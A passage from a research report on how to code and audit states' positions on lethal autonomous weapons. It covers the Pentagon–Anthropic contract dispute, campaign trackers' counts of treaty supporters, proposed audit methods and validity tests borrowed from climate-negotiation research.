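- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

All three kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this doesn't require a human to approve each attack, although people often read it that way. A commander can exercise judgement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons, so buying them under those conditions is consistent with it.

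Coders will also have a source in the United States that they lack in most countries. Congress requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice within 30 days of any change to the directive. It is unclear how much of this the public will see.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed how the Pentagon could use Claude, an AI model it already had. In July 2025 the Pentagon had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into AI contracts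 in January 2026. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th.

President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

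In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation and struck it down, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

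The evidence is too weak to code the dispute as proof that the United States wants to put Claude into autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that any frontier model was in an American autonomous weapon. The government may have been defending a principle about who makes military decisions. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

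The dispute does show that the United States refused to accept a limit. The phrase "any lawful use" is close to the American argument in Geneva that existing law is enough. A coder should record the refusal in a separate field from purchases and treat it as modest support for the code already given to the US position.

Anthropic's refusal doesn't mean it advocates a ban, either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them.

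### Definitions and dates

A purchase contradicts a statement only if the weapon meets the government's own definition. China's proposed ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics in its definition. The engineers behind the 96-drone swarm say that the drones can finish a mission "even with zero signal" and without human control. Operators couldn't stop the drones without a signal, so the swarm may meet two of the five conditions. Nothing suggests that it attacks indiscriminately or learns beyond human expectations, so China could buy thousands of these drones without contradicting its statement. The engineers made their claim on state television, where they had good reason to exaggerate.

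Systems that only advise a human raise the same issue. Probasco and colleagues mention the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta as tools that support military decisions. A government can buy any of them and still favour a ban on weapons that attack without human approval. Critics may fairly doubt how much a hurried officer adds to the machine's suggestion, but few states have taken a codable position on the quality of human control.

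A purchase can also seem to contradict a government's position only because it came first. Human Rights Watch lists Egypt among the states that by 2020 had called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In the late 1990s, Egypt acquired four American frigates fitted with Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. It bought the ships long before the UN first discussed autonomous weapons, so the purchase is not evidence that its call for a ban was insincere. Buying more such guns now would be slightly better evidence, though most proposed treaties would probably still allow them.

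### Restraint that depends on rivals

A government may sincerely want a ban on autonomous weapons and still buy them because it expects its rivals to do so. In the payoff table below, states A and B each choose whether to build these weapons. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

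Both states like mutual restraint best, but A gets its worst outcome if it restrains and B builds. Suppose A thinks B will restrain with probability p. A's expected payoff is then 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from building, so restraint is better only if p is above one half. If A puts p at 30%, it expects 1.9 from restraint and 2.3 from building, so it builds, even though it would sign a treaty that B was sure to keep.

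Now suppose A gains 5 instead of 3 from building alone. Building then gives 2 + 3p, which beats 1 + 3p whatever B does. This state would also prefer mutual restraint (4) to an arms race (2), so it too might call for a treaty. But it would cheat unless the treaty made it lose more by cheating than it gained.

Both versions of A buy the same weapons and may make the same speeches, but they respond differently to assurance. Inspections that convince A of B's restraint are enough for the first version, while the second also needs a penalty. A coder who wants to separate them should therefore look at what a government says about verification and which states must join, rather than at more purchases. Inspection would be hard because an autonomous drone may differ from a supervised one by a line of software, so p may stay low for a long time.

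Some evidence suggests that governments think this way. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed people who cared most about whether the most likely builders would take part. The states that moved to leave the landmine treaty in 2025 had complied with it for years before citing security as their reason to leave, and Russia had never joined. Public opinion follows a similar pattern. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, found that Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI.

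The explanation can become an excuse, because any government can say that it would stop if others did. The claim is more credible if the government made it before the purchase and named the conditions under which it would stop.

### Ministries, and a stricter test

A foreign ministry may write the speech while a defence ministry writes the contract, and the two may disagree. The armed forces can also be divided. CSET's earlier study found that some Chinese officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, while laboratories affiliated with the military worked on target recognition and fire control that such weapons could use. Neither group's view is simply China's, though a cabinet that approves both the speech and the purchase is more responsible for any inconsistency between them.

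A charge of insincerity therefore requires an unconditional statement and a later purchase of a weapon that falls under the government's own definition, approved by someone with authority over both the statement and the purchase. Canada's statement that it had "no plans to ever acquire" fully autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch recorded in 2020, could support such a charge. A Canadian contract for a weapon that plainly selects and attacks targets by itself would contradict that statement, but the records described here include no such contract.

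By this test, a coder would enter "no contradiction shown" for Germany and Pakistan, and "cannot tell" for China.

### Practice as evidence of the accepted norm

Some scholars think this comparison gives too much weight to speeches. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) that norms also emerge from how armies develop, test and use weapons. If many states use a weapon with little human control and few states object, that level of control becomes the standard for what is "appropriate" without any negotiation.

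Bode and Tom Watts applied the idea to air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). Armies have used air defence systems with automated functions for decades. As missiles became faster, operators increasingly supervised a machine, with seconds to decide and little information beyond what it gave them. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three crew members. Bode and Watts conclude that states have come to accept a diminished form of human control in practice, even as diplomats in Geneva call human control essential.

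A coder who relies only on statements may misread a government's position, because a government that promises "human control" may mean the kind that a Patriot missile crew has. Coders can also record which existing weapons the government treats as acceptable, which is often better evidence of what it means by human control than its speeches are.

Practice does not necessarily show acceptance. A state may use a weapon because it has no better one, and other states may keep quiet because they own something similar or know too little to object. Citizens may not accept the norm either. In every country that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, including China and the United States, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of the six military uses of AI they asked about.

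A more practical objection is that some states keep more of their weapons secret than others. Suppose two states each field ten autonomous weapons, and one discloses nine while the other discloses two. A dataset of public practice will show the first state as more than four times as permissive, though both field the same number. The United States publishes its directive and must defend its contracts in court, while Chinese tenders have disappeared from the internet. Those tenders were public largely because the army wanted bids from commercial firms, so they overrepresent what such firms can supply.

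Researchers can reduce the distortion by comparing a state with its own past instead of with other states, provided its openness has not changed much. They should also record where they looked, as they should when coding silence in speeches, because finding no purchases means little if a state publishes no budgets, tenders or contracts.

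## Trackers run by campaigns

Most published counts of governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons come from organisations campaigning for one. Their codes for individual countries look careful, and some are notably cautious. A slant is easier to find in the questions they choose and in how they, and the people who quote them, announce the counts.

### Who keeps the lists

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, prepared the 2018 report that contains the campaign's country lists, using statements posted online and notes that colleagues and Harvard law students took during the talks. In October 2019 the campaign listed 30 countries that wanted a ban, and the survey that Human Rights Watch published in August 2020 names the same 30. Human Rights Watch was behind both lists, so the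 second does not independently confirm the first.

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the campaign, surveyed European governments separately in *Keeping Control* (2017).

The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, created a monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, in 2021 and launched it in 2022. According to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Automated Decision Research year in summary* (2023), this "small team" had written profiles of 173 states by the end of 2023. The team uses First Committee votes and official statements in the First Committee, the CCW and other international forums. The summary doesn't give the team's rules for coding this material.

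The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, also publishes material on state support, including a 2024 guide for diplomats. Its *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a New York forum that the institute co-sponsored, where ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating.

Other sources mostly reuse Automated Decision Research's figures, so similar totals on an advocacy website, in a news report and in a statistics company's chart probably come from the same count. The Harvard compilation edited by Lewis (2020) is a useful contrast because it collects what states have said without sorting them into supporters and opponents.

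### From 30 to 130

The best-known total rose from 30 states in 2019 to 130 in 2026, but the question changed over that period. The table lists the main counts in order. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, produced the 2021 figure by counting 66 countries and then adding New Zealand. The 2023 figure comes from Human Rights Watch (2023), and *The Political Landscape* gives the figure for April 2025.

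| Date | Question | States |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Calls for a ban | 26 |
| May 2018 | Wants new international law | 32 |
| October 2019 | Calls for a ban | 30 |
| August 2020 | Calls for a ban | 30 |
| August 2020 | Wants a new treaty to retain human control | "Most" of 97, so at least 49 |
| December 2021 | Has explicitly called for a binding instrument | 67 |
| May 2023 | Supports a binding instrument | At least 90 |
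| April 2025 | Supports a binding instrument | 129 |
| September 2026 | Supports a binding instrument | 130 |

The table has answers to both the narrow question and a broader one on two dates, which shows the effect of changing the question. In May 2018 the broader question added only six states: Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Zambia. By August 2020 the gap was much wider. Human Rights Watch (2020) said when announcing its survey that most of the 97 countries, so at least 49, wanted a new treaty, while 30 wanted a ban. At least 19 of the 100 states that separate the two famous totals had therefore probably already spoken in favour of a treaty when the total was 30. The announcement doesn't name them, and some may have spoken only through a group.

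Changing the question was justified. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that by the end of 2021, supporters wanted to prohibit some systems and regulate the others, so a list of governments calling for a ban would have missed many of these supporters.

Group statements are harder to separate out. In its 2018 and 2019 lists, the campaign did not count the Non-Aligned Movement's 125 members individually, but invited them to make national statements. Automated Decision Research gives its total of 130 without a rule for groups. It doesn't seem to count every member of the movement automatically, since India and Belarus are members and it lists both as opponents.

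A group statement can also reflect a real change in its members' positions, as it did in the Caribbean. According to the guide by the Future of Life Institute (2024), the states of the regional organisation CARICOM signed a declaration in September 2023 calling for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument. None of them was among the 93 countries that had spoken on the subject by October 2019. Fourteen UN members belong to CARICOM, so the declaration could have moved as many as 14 states from silence to support.

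Automated Decision Research had 173 profiles at the end of 2023, and its April 2025 figures covered 195 countries. This growth can raise the count of supporters without any change in policy, because a new profile may add a country whose supportive statement is several years old.

Some governments clearly changed position. In 2020 Human Rights Watch wrote that Bulgaria had not supported proposals for a ban treaty. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Bulgaria asked for a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations. Belgium's position changed more. The campaign listed it as an opponent in 2018, and in 2026 it formally proposed negotiations.

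These causes overlap, so nobody can divide the 100 states neatly among them using the published totals. Someone with access to all the profiles could get close by finding, for each of the 130, the first national statement that meets the 2026 rule. The simplest precaution is to ask the old and new questions side by side for a year, as the campaign did in 2018.

The list of opponents changed even more, although its total was about a dozen in May 2018 and 12 in January 2026. Only six countries were on the list on both dates: Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Belgium, France, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Türkiye had left, and Belarus, Estonia, India, Japan, North Korea and Poland had joined. Some of these changes may come from stricter or looser rules for calling a state an opponent.

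### Where bias could enter

A campaign can influence the result before it reads a single statement, by choosing what to count. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) covers 58 submissions from states and groups of states. Its introduction gives five totals:

- 47 support some form of prohibition or regulation.
- 36 support a standard of human control.
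- 35 clearly support negotiating a binding instrument.
- 27 consider the CCW a suitable forum.
- 12 mention a ban on weapons that target people.

The tracker gives no total for submissions that would accept a non-binding declaration. That total would be just as easy to compile and would interest a diplomat looking for a compromise, but a campaign that considers a declaration too weak would have little use for it.

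Coders have more discretion with borderline texts. In a statement for the campaign, Human Rights Watch (2018) called a requirement for meaningful human control "the same thing as a prohibition" on these weapons. This is defensible as a legal argument, because a rule that humans must control every weapon forbids weapons without such control. But a coder who applies it will count governments that never asked for a ban as supporters of one. Human Rights Watch's entry for Colombia, which is counted among the 30 countries that want a ban, says that the country called for a treaty "to retain meaningful human control". In its 2019 list, the campaign went further and said that the Non-Aligned Movement had "continued to call for a ban", although the paper it quoted asks for "prohibitions and regulations".

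The test for opposition may have been stricter than the test for support. In Wareham's account of the April 2018 talks, five states explicitly rejected negotiating new law and about two dozen saw no need for it "at this time", but the list of opponents had about a dozen names. At least some states that saw no need for a treaty were therefore not listed as opponents. Bolivia, however, was listed as a supporter because of a single comment from 2015. If one old remark is enough to code a state as a supporter, the codebook should not require more than one recent remark to code opposition.

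Never letting positions expire also favours a campaign, because most of the states that took a position early were supporters. Nineteen of the 30 dates on the 2019 list are from 2016 or earlier. These are the dates of first calls, and Wareham reports that most of the earlier supporters repeated theirs in April 2018, so the list was more current than it looks. It would be much more out of date now. Argentina and Nicaragua were both on it, but abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in December 2025. An abstention does not withdraw a call for a treaty, but it is a good reason to check whether the government still wants one.

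The wording of the leftover category can suggest that silent governments will eventually agree. In its 2024 overview, Automated Decision Research writes that Canada "has not yet declared support" for negotiating a binding instrument, and that Bosnia and Herzegovina "has not yet declared its position". The second phrase is better because it doesn't imply which position will follow, but it would be better still without "yet".

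Finally, a campaign decides which totals to announce and how to describe them. In November 2026 the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, Nicole van Rooijen, told Edwards that "the vast majority of states worldwide" favour a binding instrument, while about a dozen oppose one. The 130 supporters make up two-thirds of the 195 countries, but the share reaches 92% only if undeclared countries are left out. The campaign has been open about emphasising good news. Human Rights Watch (2019) told diplomats in a statement that they often heard the campaign claim that "momentum is building".

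### How support for a treaty became support for a ban

In January 2026 the statistics company Statista published a chart based on Automated Decision Research's data. The accompanying text, *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026), reports that 127 countries "support the ban", 12 oppose it and 53 have yet to take a clear stance. But Automated Decision Research had asked about a legally binding instrument, not a ban.

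The new label is more accurate for opponents than for supporters. A government that rejects any binding instrument also rejects a treaty that bans autonomous weapons, so the chart classifies the 12 opponents correctly. But a government that wants a binding instrument may want to ban only a few kinds of weapon. Austria, one of the treaty's leading advocates, told the UN in 2024 that it would promote an instrument of "prohibitions and regulations", under which some autonomous weapons would remain legal. The last campaign list of countries calling for a ban had 30 countries, and no later count shows how many of the 127 supporters of a binding instrument would also call for one.

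The number is two lower than in April 2025, probably because it now leaves out the Holy See and the State of Palestine rather than because two governments changed their minds. Both are on the campaign's old list, but neither is a UN member. Leaving them out of 129 supporters would give 127.

Fleck also relabels a vote, saying that 166 countries supported "restrictions" on autonomous weapons at the UN in 2024, when they had voted for a resolution that promoted further talks. *The Political Landscape* makes a similar mistake when it says Belgium voted for an Austrian resolution that "called for the conclusion of a legally binding instrument by 2026". That resolution, from 2023, requested a report. The 2026 deadline came from a separate appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

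Journalists and designers need short labels, and "ban" is shorter than "legally binding instrument". Edwards's article uses "global ban" in its headline but refers to a treaty "restricting autonomous weapons" in its first sentence. CNA's headline, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), is both short and accurate because it uses "regulate", and the article's summary adds that the talks left open whether any measures would be binding.

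Campaigners are partly responsible for the confusion because they use the same shorthand. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) published a release whose headline referred to a treaty to ban killer robots, but wrote in it that more than 120 countries supported negotiating a treaty that "prohibits and regulates" autonomous weapons. A tracker could prevent some relabelling by publishing a standard sentence for others to copy, such as "130 states have at some time supported a binding instrument; this is not a count of states that want a ban".

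### The trackers' defence

The trackers' greatest strength is that outsiders can check them. Human Rights Watch's 2020 survey cites a source for almost every claim about a country. The campaign's 2019 list gives a date for each call for a ban, and Automated Decision Research's 2024 overview links to the governments' own submissions. A critic who thinks a country is in the wrong category can look up the text and say why.

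The overview also warns that short summaries cannot convey the full nuance of a government's position and that translation may have caused minor errors. It advises readers in doubt to consult the country's page on the tracker.

The warning about translation is justified. According to the overview, China asked, in a submission written in Chinese, for a prohibition of unacceptable weapons and "a legal instrument concluded on" acceptable ones. In its 2022 working paper, China had left the acceptable ones to each country. China may have changed its position, but an error in translation or summary is more likely.

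The overview also misstates its headline figure, "35 of the 58 submissions made by individual states". Only 49 of the 58 came from individual states, as the overview itself had just explained. One of the group texts, CARICOM's declaration, also calls for a binding instrument, so the number of individual states that clearly supported one was probably below 35.

Automated Decision Research shows little sign of being eager to add treaty supporters when a text is difficult to code. Bosnia and Herzegovina had called for "standards and regulations", which an eager coder could have read as support for a treaty, but the tracker left it undeclared. It also left Canada undeclared, although Canada had listed a treaty among the options.

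China is the best test, since a military power of its size would be the most valuable name on any list. In *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* (2017), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a protocol that "bans the development, production, and use" of fully autonomous weapons. China's call in 2018 covered only use. The campaign acknowledged this with an asterisk but still counted China towards the total, and the asterisk is lost when a journalist repeats the number. By 2024 the campaign was more cautious. Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports that Stop Killer Robots placed China among the prominent countries that were opposed or undecided.

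Diplomats can also ask for a correction if their country is misclassified. Automated Decision Research presented its work to them at the Geneva talks in May 2023. A government that opposes a treaty will probably object if a campaign calls it a supporter, but a lukewarm one may welcome the good publicity and say nothing. There is no published log of the corrections governments have requested or how the team responded.

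A campaign also has its own reason to be accurate. *Information Politics Versus Organizational Incentives* (Hill, Moore and Mukherjee, 2013), a study of Amnesty International, discusses the dilemma. Dramatic claims may attract attention and donations, but an organisation that influences governments through information loses that influence if they stop believing it. A tracker that diplomats use to plan negotiations would lose its influence in the same way. An outsider checking for bias should look at generous readings of vague statements. These are much harder to expose than an invented supporter, because a government wrongly listed as a supporter could simply deny it.

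### Tests of bias in democracy scores

Researchers have looked for this kind of bias in the scores of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties. Critics have long suspected it of rating allies of the United States too generously. Nils Steiner tested this in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias* (2016).

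If Freedom House rates a country as freer than another index does, either one could be wrong. But careless errors can't explain gaps that are consistently larger for friends of the United States. Steiner found that countries with closer American ties tended to receive better scores from Freedom House than from the other indices, most clearly during the Cold War. Earlier work by Kenneth Bollen and Pamela Paxton had traced similar patterns in democracy ratings to the individual judges who produced them. In a tracker with a small team, one person's habits can affect a large share of the codes.

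Steiner's method needs a second, independent measure of the same thing. Autonomous weapons trackers mostly lack one, because the other lists copy Automated Decision Research or come from the same campaign. Votes on resolutions are a poor substitute, so an auditor would have to create an independent measure.

### How to audit a tracker

Two people could do this in a few weeks. Neither should work for the campaign. Ideally, the campaign would propose one and a government that doubts the need for a treaty would propose the other.

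1. **Sample.** Draw 60 of the 195 countries at random.
2. **Evidence.** Collect each country's statements, including any that the tracker doesn't cite. A team could read every text fairly and still search harder for supportive ones.
3. **Masking.** Remove the names of countries and the tracker's codes.
4. **Recoding.** Have both people code every country separately under the tracker's own question and rules, then settle their differences. If they used a different question, they would be measuring the effect of the question.
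5. **Borderline cases.** Have them mark each country for which two codes are defensible, before they see which one the tracker chose.
6. **Direction.** Count how often the tracker chose the more supportive of the two.

Step 5 matters because borderline codes are not errors, so an error count would miss a lean in how they were chosen. Suppose the auditors mark 20 of the 60 countries as borderline, and the tracker's team chose the more supportive code for 15 of them. A team with no lean would choose the more supportive code for about 10, and would reach 15 or more by chance only about 2% of the time.

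The next table, also with invented numbers, shows how much a lean like this could change the total.

| Tracker's code | Auditors: supports | Auditors: undeclared | Auditors: opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports (40) | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Undeclared (16) | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Opposes (4) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The tracker lists 40 of the 60 sampled countries as supporters, while the auditors found 33. That difference is 11.7% of the sample, which would be about 23 of all 195 countries. A published total of 130 would therefore fall to about 107, with a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 17. The sample is large enough to show that the tracker leans towards coding countries as supporters, but too small to show whether the total should be nearer 90 or 124. Recoding all 195 countries would remove that uncertainty, but would take roughly three times the work.

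The tracker counted nine countries as supporters that the auditors did not, and missed two that the auditors counted. Random mistakes would not produce this table. The auditors coded 33 countries in the sample as supporters and 27 as something else, so a coder who was equally careless with both groups would miss slightly more supporters than they added.

An audit can't show why a team leans towards counting statements as support. Its members may want a higher total, or they may have spent so long among diplomats who favour a treaty that they read vague phrases as agreement. The lean may also come from a written rule, such as counting any call for a CCW protocol as support for a binding instrument. Auditors would apply the same rule and find no disagreement, so they should publish their view of the rules separately.

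Nobody appears to have published an audit like this of any campaign's tracker of positions on autonomous weapons. Until someone does, a user who needs the positions of a few countries should read the statements cited in their profiles. A user who needs the total can recode the borderline countries both ways and report the range.

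## Testing whether the codes measure positions

Coders who follow a bad rule all make the same mistake, so measuring their agreement won't reveal it. If a codebook counted every vote for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons as support for a treaty, coders would wrongly list the United States as a supporter and still reach a perfect alpha of 1. To find such mistakes, a researcher has to compare the codes with something outside the codebook.

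### From a broad idea to a country's code

Political scientists often use a framework from Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, which separates four levels.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by a term | A government's attitude to autonomous weapons |
| Systematized concept: the definition a researcher adopts | Whether the government would accept negotiations on a legally binding instrument |
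| Indicator: the procedure for giving scores | A codebook, applied to the latest national statement |
| Score | "Supports", for New Zealand in 2024 |

A measure is valid if its scores reflect the systematized concept. Validity tests therefore apply to objections about measurement, such as whether Burkina Faso should be coded from an African Group statement. Whether the concept was a good choice is a separate question, as when a critic says that a tracker should count supporters of a ban rather than supporters of any treaty.

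For position data, the tests fall into four kinds:

| Test | Question | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the codebook cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Governments with different positions on the question get the same code, or an unrelated objection changes the code |
| Convergence | Do independent sources on the same question lead to the same code? | They agree little more often than chance would predict |
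| Discrimination | Does the code differ from general alignment with the United States or the West? | It matches alignment as closely as it matches other measures of the same position |
| Prediction | Do governments with different codes later act differently? | Supporters are no more likely than undeclared states to propose or join negotiations |

### Content

A codebook can leave out part of a concept or include something outside it. Adcock and Collier give an example of each from research on democracy. Pamela Paxton found that several scholars defined democracy by universal suffrage but checked only whether men could vote. Tatu Vanhanen measured political competition partly by the share of votes that went to parties other than the largest. Critics objected that this share also measured the structure of the party system.

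The code "supports human control" would leave out almost everything Russia and Serbia disagree about, although coders could easily agree on "yes" for both. In its 2024 submission, quoted by the Lieber Institute, Russia wanted either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" to be able to intervene, and would let each state choose the forms of control. Serbia treats human control as an ethical necessity and wants a ban on weapons that lack it. Codes based on votes in New York have a different problem, because they also capture objections to the forum.

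Checking the codes against familiar cases is an easy way to find such faults. Guillermo O'Donnell rejected one indicator of how firmly democracy was established because it ranked some Latin American democracies above those of southern Europe. Similarly, a rule that classifies the United States as a treaty supporter in 2023 needs changing, even if coders who apply it agree with each other.

### How researchers checked climate and European Union data

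Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, offer the closest model for a tracker. They coded what governments asked for in the two years before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, using 43 UN documents with more than 1,600 pages of proposed legal text. Three coders tried the codebook on 25 pages, revised it, and tried it on 25 more, after which they agreed in over 80% of cases. If a country had made no submission of its own, Bailer and Weiler used its group's submission.

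They also interviewed delegates from 56 countries about their governments' positions. The positions coded from documents correlated with the delegates' answers at 0.92 on how far developed countries should cut emissions by 2020, and at 0.69 on payments to help poorer countries cut theirs. Much of the gap is probably because coders can copy a numerical emissions target but have to judge where a paragraph belongs on the payments scale, which runs from 0 for purely voluntary contributions to 100 for mandatory ones of at least 2% of GDP.

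Positions coded from submissions and interviews can correlate highly even when governments exaggerate in their submissions. If every government asked for ten points more in its submission than it admitted in the interview, the correlation would still be 1. Bailer and Weiler point out that developing countries in climate talks had a reason to overstate demands that others would pay for. Researchers should therefore compare the average positions in the two sources as well as calculate the correlation.

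A measure that is valid for one purpose can become invalid when its data are reused for another. Bailer and Weiler call a position cooperative if it is close to the median demand, which was a cut of 42.5%. Bolivia asked for 49%, so it was 6.5 points from the median, as far as a government that asked for 36%. Treating the two as equal makes sense in a study of compromise but would be badly wrong in a measure of climate ambition.

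Genovese (2013), in *States' Interests at the Climate Change Negotiations*, coded National Communications, the reports on emissions and policies that members of the UN climate convention must file. She chose them over submissions because submissions are voluntary, and governments that write none drop out of the data. Of the 192 members, 89 had filed a report for her first period (2001–04) and 84 for her second (2008–11). She coded the reports on 22 issues in the first period and 23 in the second. Since one report can run to 100,000 words, she searched for keywords and coded only the relevant passages.

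Genovese then ran Wordfish on the English-language reports. Its estimates correlated with the main dimension of her hand-coded data at 0.70 for the first period and 0.68 for the second. This is limited support because she applied both methods to the same reports. If a report on emissions reveals little about what a country's diplomats would accept, neither method can measure their position well. Germany and Japan came out near one end of the scale, and Madagascar and Nigeria near the other. Genovese acknowledges that the main dimension of her hand-coded data may simply separate developed from developing countries, which would be a failure of discrimination.

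A third dataset, built by Paula Castro, records when one country or coalition supported or opposed another in the talks. Four coders went through the daily conference reports of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin and found 62,097 such occasions between 1995 and 2013 (Castro and Kammerer 2021, *Institutionalization of a cleavage*). In November 1999, for example, the EU discussed a way to make all countries limit their emissions, and China and India replied that developed countries had the main responsibility. The coders recorded that China and India opposed the EU and agreed with each other.

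Cohen's kappa for support versus opposition was between 0.90 and 0.98, so the coders almost always read the bulletin the same way. Their agreement doesn't show that the bulletin covers the talks fully. Its writers summarise, and they don't attribute statements from closed meetings, where much of the hard bargaining probably happens. The data record who sided with whom, but not what each government wanted. The coding counts speaking on another country's behalf as cooperation, so a country that often speaks for a large group may look more cooperative than it is.

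Researchers in the Decision-making in the European Union project asked experts to place each government on each disputed issue, then compared the answers with documents. Bailer and Weiler note that interviews help identify the crucial issues and how much each matters to a government, which is hard to learn from texts. However, an expert who knows the outcome of a negotiation may remember a government's position as closer to that outcome than it was. Documents written before the negotiation ended are a useful check on this.

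A tracker of positions on autonomous weapons could use the same design with little work. Several people who attended the GGE's sessions could each judge where 30 governments stand on legal form, forum and timing, without seeing the tracker's codes.

A coding project could also test its rule for attributing group statements to member governments. Castro (2020), in *National interests and coalition positions on climate change*, describes coalition positions as compromises between members. Bailer and Weiler defend using them, arguing that a country that disagreed could have objected or written its own submission, but small delegations are less able to do this than large ones. Where a government has spoken both alone and through a group, a researcher can code the two statements separately. If the codes often differ, codes based only on group statements deserve little trust.

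### A convergence table for autonomous weapons

A convergence table lists each government's tracker code beside its vote and its own statement. The dates of all three should be as close as possible. The statement should be the latest one that the government made in its own name and that bears on a treaty. The researcher should leave a cell blank rather than guess.

The tracker codes below come from Automated Decision Research's January 2026 list of 12 opponents and, for Argentina and Canada, from its 2024 overview. The vote is the plenary vote of 1 December 2025. "Yes or absent" means the state neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

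| State | Tracker | Vote | Statement | Likely reason for any mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Opposes | No | No grounds for new restrictions (2024) | No mismatch |
| United States | Opposes | No | Proposed work on a non-binding instrument (2026) | No mismatch |
| Belarus | Opposes | No | "Flexible" about a treaty (2014) | The statement is old |
| United Kingdom | Opposes | Yes or absent | Resisted being bound (2026) | The vote concerned talks, not a treaty |
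| Australia | Opposes | Yes or absent | Saw no need for a treaty (as of 2020) | The vote concerned talks, not a treaty |
| India | Opposes | Yes or absent | National responsibility, but also stronger international rules (2019) | The statement is vague and the vote concerned talks |
| Argentina | Supports | Abstain | Supported a binding instrument (2024) | The position may have changed |
| Canada | Undeclared | Yes or absent | Unclear what gaps a treaty would fill (2024) | No mismatch, since the vote doesn't settle the treaty question |
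| China | Not listed as opposed | Abstain | Would support a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" (2025) | The support is conditional |
| Germany | Not listed as opposed | Yes or absent | Resisted being bound (2026) | It may want a treaty later, or the earlier reading was too generous |

The vote would be a poor substitute for the tracker. Only five of the 12 listed opponents voted no. Poland abstained, and the other six (Australia, Estonia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) neither voted no nor abstained. Burundi voted no but is not on the list. If we divide the 193 UN members into opponents and everyone else, the list and the vote match for 185 of them, or 96%, but the correlation is only 0.57. Its maximum possible value was 0.70, because the list has 12 opponents and only six countries voted no.

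The sources match much better for the 14 governments that the Lieber Institute named in February 2025 as examples of its three camps. The three traditionalists, Israel, Russia and the United States, are all on the list of opponents and voted no. The other 11 are not on the list, and none voted no or abstained.

But people choose clear cases as examples, so this is an easy test. The Lieber Institute and the tracker also used the same documents, the governments' 2024 submissions to the UN. Their agreement partly means that two readers understood those documents in the same way, which is closer to reliability than to validity. The difference matters for France and Germany, because the camps, the list and the vote all gave no sign of their resistance in Geneva in November 2026.

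### Error or a different concept

When two sources disagree, one of them may be wrong, or they may measure different things. Adcock and Collier give an example of the second case from Kenneth Bollen's work. Bollen found that voter turnout correlated poorly with other proposed indicators of democracy. He concluded that turnout measured a separate concept, political participation, not that the turnout figures were wrong.

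The British and Australian rows look like a case of this kind, and the pattern across all countries supports this. Seven listed opponents did not vote no, while only one state voted no without being listed. Random errors in the list would probably have added several false opponents too, because so many more countries could be wrongly listed.

For Argentina and Belarus, the dates differ, so each source may be right about its own year.

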